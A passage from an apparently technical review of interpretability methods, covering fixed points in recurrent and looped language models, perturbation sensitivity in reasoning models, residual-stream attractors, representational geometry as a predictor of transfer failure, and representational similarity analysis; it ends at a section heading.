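If x stays at 0, the unit settles at 0, and if x stays at 1, it settles at 2. If x alternates between 1 and 0, the unit ends up alternating between 4/3 and 2/3, which are not fixed points for either input. A network that reads text receives a new word at every step, so fixed points for a constant input are at best a guide to its behaviour.

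### Computing every fixed point

For some networks, researchers can compute all the fixed points instead of searching for them. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do this with a manageable amount of computation if the network's activation function is piecewise linear and its weight matrix has low rank.

A ReLU is piecewise linear, with one straight piece where the unit is off and another where it is on. For any given pattern of on and off units, the whole network is linear, so a researcher can find its fixed point by solving a set of linear equations. She keeps the solution only if it switches on the units she assumed were on. Working through every pattern finds every fixed point, but N units have 2^N patterns, which means solving about 10³⁰ sets of equations for 100 units.

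Low rank removes most of these patterns. In a network of rank R, the N × N matrix of recurrent weights is the product of an N × R matrix and an R × N matrix. Without outside input, activity that starts in a certain flat space of R dimensions then stays there. If R is 2, this space is a plane, and each unit switches on or off along one straight line across it. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns for three units never occurs. Because each new line can cross each earlier line only once, 100 lines make at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. The general limit is

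C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For a fixed rank, this grows in proportion to N^R at most, and each region requires the solution of only R equations instead of N.

The saving depends on the rank being very low. With 100 units and rank 10, the limit is about 19 trillion regions. Many trained networks also lack the required form. An LSTM, for example, uses smooth functions with no straight pieces. Pals and colleagues apply the method to low-rank networks fitted to brain recordings, so the guarantee covers the fitted network's fixed points but not how well that network matches the brain. They tested the fit on a case with a known answer, using data from a rank-2 network trained to remember an angle. The fitted network recovered the original's approximate ring of fixed points.

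### Three kinds of time in a transformer

Fixed-point analysis needs a single rule that the network applies repeatedly. Researchers have looked for such a rule in transformers across layers, across generated tokens and, in some models, across repeated passes through the same layers.

If layers are the steps, the state is the residual stream:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ))

In an ordinary transformer, f differs from layer to layer, so layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged. The model also applies each layer only once, so the state has no long-run behavior under any one layer. The stack of layers therefore has no fixed points or attractors in the strict sense. Researchers can still compute the Jacobian of each layer and multiply these matrices to find how a small disturbance in an early layer affects later ones.

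Generated tokens are a better match, because the model uses the same weights to produce each one. The difficulty is that the state is much larger than the newest token's hidden state. A transformer reads its whole context through attention, the operation that lets one token draw on the vectors of earlier ones, so the state consists of everything stored for all the tokens in the context. Between steps, the model also has to choose one token from a fixed vocabulary, which turns gradual changes into sudden ones.

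A looped model, also known as a recurrent-depth model, runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The weights and the prompt stay the same from pass to pass, so the model is a recurrent network with constant input:

z(r+1) = F(z(r), x)

Here z is the state after r passes and x is the prompt. Sussillo and Barak designed their method for this situation.

### Looped models that settle

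In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 mathematics problems and measured the distance between the state at each pass and the state at the 128th. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

In the models that settled, each layer in the loop had its own fixed point. For example, suppose that for the single unit with an alternating input, one layer halves the state and the next halves it and adds 1. One pass through both layers takes h to 0.25h + 1, and repeated passes settle at 2/3 after the first layer and 4/3 after the second. The state then follows the same closed path on every pass. Blayney and colleagues proved that if the whole loop reaches a fixed point, every layer in it does too, and the attention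 patterns stop changing.

To test whether this stability depends on training, they examined untrained 12-layer models with random weights. None was stable without input injection, which feeds the encoded prompt back into the loop at every pass. Most were stable with it, but a model with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers, which rescale activations to control their size, was not. A linear approximation partly explains this result. Without injection, the loop copies its old state forward in full, so the relevant eigenvalues equal 1. Mixing in the prompt through randomly initialised weights usually brings them below 1. In three ordinary models that had been converted into loops and trained, the largest eigenvalue was between 0.45 and 0.52. Because the test changed only the architecture, it is causal evidence that the fixed points come largely from the architecture, as they did in the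 Continuous Thought Machine.

The same experiment showed that a shrinking angle between successive states does not always mean the model is converging. In one unstable design, the angle shrank because the state was growing without limit, so each new addition changed its direction less.

In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a practical prediction based on the idea of a fixed point. An ordinary looped model stores a separate set of vectors for every pass through the loop, which later tokens read through attention. If only the end point matters, the model should need only the vectors from the last pass. The tests used models trained with five passes. When training traced errors back through all five, discarding the earlier vectors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21 per cent, and running the model for 64 passes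 instead of five raised it by more than 25 per cent. When training traced errors back through only the last two passes, the increases were at most 3 and 2 per cent respectively. Whether the model formed usable fixed points therefore depended on how it was trained.

The difference also affected performance on tasks. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained at a fixed depth with errors backpropagated through every pass, scored 50.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, but only 21.2 per cent when it kept just the final vectors. With the same restriction, models trained at varying depths, which they partly learned to choose, stayed within 0.4 points of their full average over a set of tasks while using a third of the memory. The experiment changed what the models could read and measured the effect, which makes it one of the clearest causal tests of a dynamical claim about language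 models. It shows that the computation settles, but not what the models compute before it does.

Tokens in the same text settle at different depths. Huang and colleagues counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2 per cent per pass for the rest of the run, and found that later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. Researchers disagree about whether looped models should settle at all. Some developers train for fixed points and run many passes, while others, including Ouro's, use a small, fixed number. Most language models have no loop, so these results don't directly apply to them.

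### Small disturbances and generated text

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, asked whether a model that writes out its reasoning behaves like a chaotic system. In such a system, the gap between two almost identical starting states grows exponentially on average. The rate of growth is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. They made tiny random changes to the vectors representing a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 generate text from each set of vectors. The model always chose the most probable next token, so token selection added no randomness.

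Small changes led to different texts, but the gap did not grow smoothly. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the model at first wrote identical text from both versions, and the distance between the hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually the accumulated difference changed a single token. From then on the model was continuing two different texts, and the hidden states moved apart quickly. Exponential curves generally fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers instead used the number of tokens before the first difference.

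They also tested causally how the disturbance travels by limiting how far back each token could attend. With a window of one token, the texts never diverged, as expected from the transformer's design, in which only attention carries information between positions. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately, and with large windows, they diverged after a delay. Intermediate windows often prevented divergence altogether, because identical new tokens filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt before the disturbance changed any choice. This protection was less predictable than the result for a window of one.

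Jaca and colleagues then computed Jacobians for the parts of each layer. Attention and the feed-forward network (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) could both enlarge a disturbance, while normalisation counteracted the growth. Across the whole model, a disturbance grew in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank near the end. They found the same pattern in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters.

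These results show that the model is sensitive to small changes, but they are weaker evidence of chaos in the strict sense. A matrix that can stretch a disturbance in one direction for one step may not keep doing so. A sudden divergence can also occur without chaos, when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable and a small change determines which one is chosen. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that the discrete choice of tokens prevents a reliable overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. Their other evidence is descriptive and includes plots of when the state returns near an earlier position and estimates of the dimension of its path.

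Two other studies of generated text show that such descriptions establish little by themselves. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) borrowed an index from research on wakefulness and anaesthesia. It combines long-range correlations in activity with changes in how synchronized different units are. They computed it for GPT-2-medium while the model answered complex questions, and compared the result with repetitive text, very random sampling and two kinds of damage to the model, using 15 trials per condition. Only the difference from random sampling remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The damage was in blocks 20 to 23, but the recordings came from earlier blocks (1, 4, 7 and 10). The damage could therefore affect the recordings only by changing the text that the model had already written, so the index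 partly measures differences in the text.

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) analysed more than 25,000 written chains of reasoning from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The cosine between successive changes in the hidden state was about −0.4 in law, science, code and mathematics, which Anderson interprets as a universal oscillation in how transformers reason. But independent random states would give almost the same value. If each state is drawn independently with variance σ², two successive changes share the middle state with opposite signs, so their expected product is −σ². Each change has an expected squared length of 2σ², so the cosine is close to −0.5. A value of −0.4 may therefore show little more than that neighbouring tokens have rather different states.

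### Attractors without a repeated rule

Studies that follow the residual stream through an ordinary model's layers use the term "attractor" more loosely. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted the stream in a few dimensions and found that it follows a curved path, which looks attracted to certain regions in the lower layers. "Attractor-like" describes only the shape of this path, because the model applies each layer only once. They also found that the activations of individual units are strongly continuous from one layer to the next, and that activations change faster and become denser in later layers. The continuity surprised them because the stream's axes have no special standing. However, each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so if the additions are small compared with what is already there, the values will be continuous along any set of axes.

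Their later work, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), examined the Jacobians directly. According to Jaca and colleagues, it found that early layers mostly rotate small disturbances, while late layers come close to stretching or shrinking them along fixed perpendicular directions. Disturbances also became confined to fewer dimensions with depth. This analysis doesn't require every layer to apply the same rule, because each Jacobian describes a single layer.

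Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, found that prompts about the same subject, such as *Harry Potter* or the Python programming language, produce similar states at certain middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, even if the prompts share few words. They suggest that the layers together act as a contractive map, which brings points closer together, with a separate attractor for each concept. To support this, they fitted a contractive map to each concept, applied it repeatedly to the starting states and compared the results with the model's actual states.

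A good fit is weak evidence for this account, because a map that sends every starting point straight to the average of a cluster is also contractive and fits well whenever the cluster is tight. The fit therefore adds little to the observation that the states cluster. The clusters may also reflect more than the concept, such as writing style. When Chytas and Singh combined two collections of English sentences in different styles, they found two attractors for English.

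Their interventions are more convincing, but don't test the dynamical explanation. In practice, Chytas and Singh calculate an attractor by averaging a layer's hidden states over examples of a concept. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. A rival method that needs paired examples reached 39.5 and stayed closer to the reference text. They also switched the programming language of the model's output by adding the average for another language. These experiments show that the average vectors can change what the model writes, but steering with them could work just as well if no layer were contractive.

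### Reading errors from the path

The change each layer makes to a model's state might reveal whether the model is processing a correct answer. A layer's full state contains a lot of information about wording and topic, and a probe that relies on this information can work on one data set but fail on the next. Subtracting one layer's state from the next removes much of what stays constant between them. An earlier method, *Truth as a Trajectory*, used only these differences.

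*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that using only the changes between layers discards too much, because the same change can mean different things depending on where the state is. In the sentiment networks, for example, a word had one effect when the state was on the line attractor and another when "not" had pushed it off. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a linear probe on the full state at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct answer 68.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent for a detector that used only the differences between layers. However, the full state also contained much more information about the answer's wording.

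The researchers therefore kept the differences and added two limited descriptions of location. One assigns the state to one of 128 learned regions. The other records the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle-to-late layers. A small network combines the differences and both descriptions into a score for each candidate answer. They trained this detector on one set of questions at a time and tested it on sets it had not seen. After training on ARC-Challenge, it chose correctly on 75.2 per cent of questions from the other sets, compared with 63.2 for the differences alone and 64.1 for the linear probe. Across all six training sets, it beat the differences alone by 7 to 12 points and the probe by 10 to 21. It also scored highest in two larger models.

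Making the network that reads the differences four times as wide did not close the gap, which suggests that the new detector's advantage did not come only from having more capacity. Adding either description of location helped on nearly every set of questions. But the region alone often predicted correctness poorly. On a test of specialist facts, its predictions were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for always guessing "wrong".

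The title is broader than the experiment. The model reads a question together with a supplied answer, and the detector picks the best of several candidates. It does not judge an answer on its own or find the faulty step in a chain of reasoning. It also needs labelled examples and separate training for each model. The experiment did not alter the model's activations, so it shows that the path contains information about correctness but does not test whether the model uses it. A much simpler method, choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, sometimes did better. It beat the detector on all three tests in which the wrong answers differ from a correct text by a single fact, scoring 72.3 per cent against 58.2 per cent on news articles. On the reasoning questions, the detector was about 18 points ahead.

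## Can the shape of a network's responses predict where it will fail?

Researchers normally measure how well an image classifier works on a new kind of picture by testing it on labeled examples, but they can't do this if they don't yet know what the new pictures will be. SueYeon Chung, who wrote *Neural population geometry* with Larry Abbott, has since worked with other colleagues on predicting a network's performance on unfamiliar classes from the shape of its responses to familiar ones.

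### Tangled and untangled classes

Pictures of dogs produce a cloud of activations in an image network, called a class manifold, and pictures of cats produce another. At the start of the network the two manifolds are tangled, and no flat boundary can separate them. This is because moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, so two photographs of the same dog can be further apart in pixel space than a photograph of a dog and one of a cat. A trained network rearranges the manifolds layer by layer until a flat boundary can separate them. In 2007, the neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox described this process as untangling and argued that the brain's visual system does something similar.

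A flat boundary can also exist just because a layer has thousands of units and only a few hundred points to separate. A stricter measure is how few dimensions the classes need to stay separable. The analyst replaces the layer's activations with a smaller number of random weighted sums of them (a random projection), checks whether a flat boundary still separates the classes, and repeats this for many random draws. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of sums for which the classes stay separable at least half the time. Manifold capacity is the number of classes, P, divided by N_crit, so it is high if the classes need few dimensions.

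*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses two classes in a plane to show that random projections reveal a difference that accuracy at the best possible boundary does not. Suppose the classes are elliptical clouds whose centres lie 2 units to the left and right of a vertical boundary, each with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. A readout of the horizontal position alone classifies 97.7 per cent of points correctly, however tall the clouds are. A readout along a 45-degree diagonal still gets 97.5 per cent right if the vertical standard deviation is 0.2, but only 65 per cent if it is 5. Almost any readout direction therefore works for the short clouds, but only a narrow range works for the tall ones. This matters because a classifier trained on limited data rarely finds the best direction exactly.

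### From single points to whole classes

The theory of capacity began with single points. A perceptron, the simplest artificial classifier, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and gives one of two answers depending on the sign, so its boundary is flat. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted how many ways of splitting P points into two groups such a boundary can achieve in N dimensions. Unless the points line up in some special way, the number is

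2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For example, there are 16 ways to split four points in a plane, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, exactly half. The same holds whenever P = 2N. In high dimensions the change around this value is abrupt. With 100 dimensions, a perceptron can achieve nearly every split of 150 points but hardly any split of 250. Its capacity is therefore 2 points per dimension.

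*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extended this theory to whole classes, where every point of a class must fall on the same side of the boundary. If each class shrinks to a point, the capacity is still 2. If each class is an infinite flat sheet of D dimensions, the capacity is only 1/(D + ½), which is about 0.095 for D = 10.

Real classes lie between these extremes, and the theory uses anchor points to locate them. An anchor point is a point of the class, or a weighted average of several, that helps determine the best boundary. It moves if the other classes move or change sides. Varying the positions and sides of the other classes produces a distribution of anchor points for each class, and the spread of that distribution gives the class a radius and a dimension. The capacity for such classes is close to the capacity for balls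 with the same radius and dimension.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured these quantities in classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In AlexNet, an early and influential network, the classes had more than 80 dimensions near the input but only about 20 by the final feature layer, after rising in between. Their radius shrank from over 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity began at the level expected for random points and ended about ten times higher. An untrained copy of the network hardly improved capacity, so most of the untangling came from training. When the researchers assigned photographs to classes at random, the trained network did not untangle those classes.

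The early formulas assumed that researchers label the classes at random and that any correlations between classes have a simple statistical form. Both assumptions often fail in brain recordings. In *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) dropped both assumptions in a framework they call GLUE. GLUE works directly with the classes in the data and the distinctions that matter for the task. On neural recordings, its capacity estimates matched brute-force simulations much better than those from the earlier formulas did.

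### Dimension, radius and utility

GLUE splits the critical dimension into parts:

N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²))

P is again the number of classes. The other three terms all come from the anchor points.

- D_eff, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points of a class vary. It falls if different classes vary in similar directions.
- R_eff, the effective radius, is the size of this variation relative to the position of the class's centre. It falls if a class becomes tighter or if the centres of different classes move apart.
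- Ψ_eff, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1. It falls if the network compresses its classes without making them much easier to separate.

For two classes with D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and utility Ψ_eff = 0.9, the formula gives 20 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11.1 dimensions. Halving the effective dimension halves the result to about 5.6, while halving the radius reduces it to about 4.4. If the radius shrank to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the result would be 0.2 dimensions, which is too few to separate anything. Utility therefore has to fall as the classes tighten, approaching zero as they collapse to points.

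A more common measure of dimension is the participation ratio. The analyst finds the variance λ along each principal component of a class and computes

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give a participation ratio of 10, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The ratio does not depend on the task, because it is calculated without the positions of the other classes. For example, the short and tall ellipses both have a participation ratio of 1.08, because one standard deviation is five times the other in each case, but a diagonal readout separates the short ones far better.

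### A warning sign in small networks

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether such measures can predict how well a network will do on classes it has never seen. They trained several types of image network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They trained 48 networks for each pairing of network type with one of two training algorithms, using every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random starts. Every network correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the training pictures and between 88 and 95 per cent of the test pictures.

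The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its second-to-last layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which occur in CIFAR-10. The probe's accuracy could differ widely between networks that were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10.

Effective dimension, effective utility and the participation ratio, all measured only on CIFAR-10, consistently predicted these differences. Networks with lower values did worse on the new classes. Test accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active units, correlated weakly and inconsistently with the outcome. The pattern held for shallower and deeper networks, for both training algorithms and for a second set of new classes from ImageNet. Measuring the geometry on the training images gave the same pattern, so the method doesn't need held-out data.

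The result for dimension may seem surprising, because a low D_eff makes the ten training classes easier to separate. But a network can lower D_eff by discarding whatever doesn't help to tell those ten apart, including details that a new task might need. Chou and colleagues connect this to shortcut learning, in which a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and then fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. This is an interpretation, since they did not identify any shortcuts in their networks. The results would look the same if the networks had learned ten sound but narrow distinctions.

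Older experiments make it more plausible that over-compression does harm. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture on ImageNet with nine loss functions, the measures of error that training tries to reduce. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, at 77.0 per cent. A variant called cosine softmax reached 77.9 per cent and separated the classes more strongly, largely by reducing the variation within them. But when the researchers froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on them to recognise models of car, the standard network scored 60.3 per cent and the variant 36.7 per cent. Because the researchers deliberately changed the loss, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation across networks, although a new loss may alter more than compression.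 When they retrained all the layers on the cars, both networks scored 91.3 per cent.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) also found that image networks with higher-dimensional activity were better at learning new categories. They computed dimension over all images together, not class by class.

Theory gives more qualified support. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for the error of a simple readout that learns a new task from p examples. The participation ratio appears in only one term,

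π / (2 p c² PR)

where c measures how strongly the activity of single units correlates with the properties that the task depends on. Doubling the dimension therefore reduces the error as much as doubling the number of examples, provided that c stays the same. In the networks they studied, however, c tended to fall as the dimension rose. The whole term also shrinks towards zero as p grows, so on this account a high dimension helps most when examples are scarce. Chou and colleagues trained their probes on full data sets, where the formula predicts a smaller benefit.

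### Choosing between two versions of a model

The more realistic test used models that other people had trained. The PyTorch library offers many image classifiers in two versions, v1 and v2, with the same architecture but different training. The v2 versions are more accurate on ImageNet, so most users would choose them. Chou and colleagues measured D_eff and Ψ_eff on ImageNet for 20 such pairs. If both measures were higher for one version by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted that this version would do better on new classes. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then trained linear probes on nine other data sets, covering pets, flowers, food, wildlife, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

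The predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was correct in only 37 per cent. A selection of the pairs shows how much the results varied:

| Architecture | D_eff (v1 / v2) | ImageNet accuracy, % (v1 / v2) | Aircraft accuracy, % (v1 / v2) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V3 Large | 13.07 / 10.06 | 74.0 / 75.3 | 41.6 / 34.9 | 7 of 9 |
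| RegNet Y 1.6GF | 11.06 / 8.60 | 78.0 / 80.9 | 42.8 / 25.9 | 8 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48 / 9.14 | 78.3 / 82.3 | 35.5 / 23.2 | 7 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 9.19 / 10.59 | 78.5 / 81.6 | 27.6 / 28.0 | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 / 6.49 | 85.2 / 88.1 | 45.5 / 55.8 | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 / 8.32 | 85.7 / 88.6 | 46.9 / 55.2 | 1 of 9 |

The reported totals don't quite match the described experiment. Chou and colleagues write that the method favoured v1 in 14 pairs and v2 in one, 15 in total. But 126 comparisons on nine data sets correspond to 14 pairs, and their full table lists 14, of which 13 favour v1. The 37 per cent figure matches 67 out of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 pairs. On the 14 pairs alone, ImageNet accuracy would have been right about a third of the time.

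A more serious problem is that v1 usually won. Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have been correct in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67 per cent). The geometric method was correct in only seven more, all from a single pair, Wide ResNet, where it favoured v2. Identifying this exception counts in the method's favour, but one exception is little evidence that the measurements do more than detect the newer training recipe. The newer recipes often include label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less confident answers, and Kornblith and colleagues had already found that label smoothing makes frozen features less useful for most new tasks.

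The 126 comparisons also aren't independent, because each of the 14 pairs counts nine times and eight of the pairs come from one architecture family, RegNet. The outcome depended on the data set as well. On pets, v2 did better in 11 of the 14 pairs, perhaps because ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog. A single value of D_eff can't reflect how closely a new task resembles the old one.

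The method also can't predict a model's absolute accuracy. The first version of ResNet-152 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, have nearly the same effective dimension (9.48 and 9.56), but ResNet-152 classified 48 per cent of the cars correctly and ViT-B/16 classified 80 per cent. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that measures of dimension are comparable only between similar architectures. The method can thus rank two versions of a model, but it doesn't identify the classes or pictures on which either will fail.

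GLUE may not be necessary. Other measures of compression, including the participation ratio, were correct 62 to 76 per cent of the time when used alone or in pairs, and some did slightly better than D_eff and Ψ_eff together. The participation ratio doesn't use information about the task, so these results don't show that the more elaborate, task-related measures are worth the extra work.

### Where the relation breaks down

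The method did worst on the two largest vision transformers, which were also the most accurate models in the test. In ViT-L/16, the effective dimension fell from 9.56 in v1 to 6.49 in v2, the largest drop of any pair, yet v2 did better on five of the nine data sets. In ViT-H/14, v1 did better on only one of the nine.

These pairs were trained differently from the others. All the transformers first learned from a much larger collection of images than ImageNet. For v1, the developers then trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet, and for v2 they adjusted the whole network. Galanti and colleagues, whom Chou and colleagues cite, had found that even very tight classes can transfer well if a network has trained on enough classes with enough examples. This may help explain the result, and if so, the warning sign applies mainly to networks with narrow training. But the smaller ViT-B/16 doesn't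 fit this explanation, because it had the same kind of training and the predictions for it were correct on seven of nine data sets.

The relation also fails for corrupted pictures of familiar classes. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on pictures with added noise, fog, pixelation and other corruptions, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a reliable one. The relation reverses in untrained networks, because their class manifolds have a very high dimension but their features generalise poorly. A high D_eff is therefore a good sign only among trained networks with similar accuracy on the original task.

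The benefit of choosing the right version may not last. When the researchers retrained all the layers on flowers or cars, v1 sometimes learned faster at first, but v1 and v2 ended with similar accuracy.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) reports that many estimates of dimension change with the number of inputs and units sampled, and with noise. Chou and colleagues used 50 pictures per class and repeated the sampling 100 times for the ImageNet models, which makes comparisons among those models fairer, but the values still depend on the sampling. In *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, Westheimer (2026) similarly warns that conclusions from brain recordings apply only to the neurons measured.

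None of the tests involved language models, and Chou and colleagues list language as an open challenge. Other researchers have begun to measure manifold capacity in language models. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how separable concepts are as a model reasons, and *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses capacity to study how prompts adapt a model to a task. Some work on language models also uses "manifold" for the curved structure that a single concept forms, which is different from a class manifold. Predicting failure in a language model would first require defining failure. Accuracy is the obvious measure for a new set of image classes, but a chatbot can fail by inventing a fact, following a malicious instruction or giving bad advice, and it isn't clear which clouds of activations to compare for each.

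Independent groups do not appear to have repeated the ImageNet test. The main extension later in 2026, *Two Speeds of Learning*, came from the same laboratory and applied GLUE to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to succeed on test examples only much later. The networks, including small transformers, learned tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. Their internal geometry improved gradually while test accuracy was still near chance, and the final readout fitted the training examples before the layers below it had formed useful representations. The same measurements indicated that a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits was an artefact of an unusual training set-up, which made the internal representation worse at first.

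This usefully diagnoses something that the accuracy curves hide, but it is not a replication, because the test examples belong to the same task as the training examples. In that setting, a low N_crit is a good sign and a lower dimension helps to produce it, but for transfer to new classes a lower dimension is the warning sign. Anyone who uses these measurements therefore has to know which kind of generalisation matters before judging whether a given value is good.

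### Can a marker work before anyone knows why?

Chou and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it to medicine. Doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease well before anyone had mapped how the body processes fats, and a blood test was useful in the meantime. They argue that measuring a whole network could similarly help predict failure before researchers have worked out its features and circuits. Their other example is that drugs acting on serotonin treated depression decades before scientists understood serotonin's role in mood, but this supports a different claim because it concerns treatment rather than prediction.

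The cholesterol argument is right that a marker needs a stable relation to the outcome, and that counting cases can establish one. But doctors trust cholesterol because they have followed very large numbers of patients, whereas the test on ImageNet models used only 14 pairs. A marker also has to improve on simpler indicators, as the first of the four tests for safety-relevant understanding requires. The geometric measures clearly did this in the CIFAR-10 experiments. In the ImageNet test they predicted much better than accuracy did, but barely better than always choosing the older version.

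Not knowing the mechanism becomes a problem when the relation changes. Doctors who know why a marker works can often tell which patients it will be wrong for. Nobody could have predicted that the relation would hold for RegNets and fail for the largest vision transformers. The researchers found this out only by training probes on the new data sets, a step that a marker is supposed to make unnecessary. A developer with a new architecture would have to run the same check before trusting the measurement.

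Acting on a marker is riskier still. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the late 1980s the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, but patients who took the drugs were more likely to die. Chou and colleagues suggest that developers might train networks to avoid over-compression, which could lead to a similar mistake. For instance, adding random noise to a layer's activations would raise the dimension of every class without adding any information about new classes.

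Zhu and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence. They trained image and video classifiers to keep their features varied and uncorrelated, which improved performance on unfamiliar data. This is close to the intervention Chou and colleagues propose, but it did not target D_eff or Ψ_eff. A direct test would train matched networks with and without a penalty on low effective dimension, keep their ordinary accuracy equal, and compare them on new classes. Until someone does this, a low effective dimension justifies testing a model more thoroughly before using it on new classes, but not changing how it is trained.

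## What can representational similarity analysis show, and what does it hide?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems, whereas manifold capacity and effective dimension describe one network at a time. RSA presents both systems with the same stimuli, measures the distance between each system's responses to each pair of stimuli, and correlates the two tables of distances. A few large distances can dominate the correlation, so two systems can look almost identical even though one computes something the other doesn't.

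### From responses to a single score

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call each system's table of distances its representational dissimilarity matrix. For *n* stimuli, it holds n(n − 1)/2 distances, one for each pair. Common choices of distance are Euclidean (straight-line) distance and 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns, which doesn't depend on how strongly the system responds overall. To compare the two tables, researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs in each table, from most to least alike.

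The idea goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who argued in 1970 that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this match between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2019) traces the comparison of distance tables to it. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini developed the idea into a general method for neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Because they compared distances, they did not have to match a model's units to neurons or to voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. Renumbering the units doesn't change the distance between two responses, and neither does rotating the activation space, if the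 distance is Euclidean.

A comparison of distances can also reveal structure that a probe would miss. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger in which activity in V1, an early visual area, was enough to identify the colour a person was seeing. But the arrangement of the responses matched the way people perceive colours only in V4, a later area. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared computer vision models with a high-level visual area using 96 stimuli, which gave 4,560 distances per system.

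Abdou and colleagues applied the method to two early language models, BERT and ELMo. They found that BERT's layers differed most in how they represented the sentences that people looked at longest. This link may only reflect sentence complexity, since a standard measure of syntactic complexity also correlated with reading time, at 0.66.

Many of the same studies use two related measures. Let X and Y hold the two systems' responses, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

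CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA equals 1 if the two sets of responses differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale. Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections, and X and Y must have the same number of columns.

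### A feature that barely affects the score

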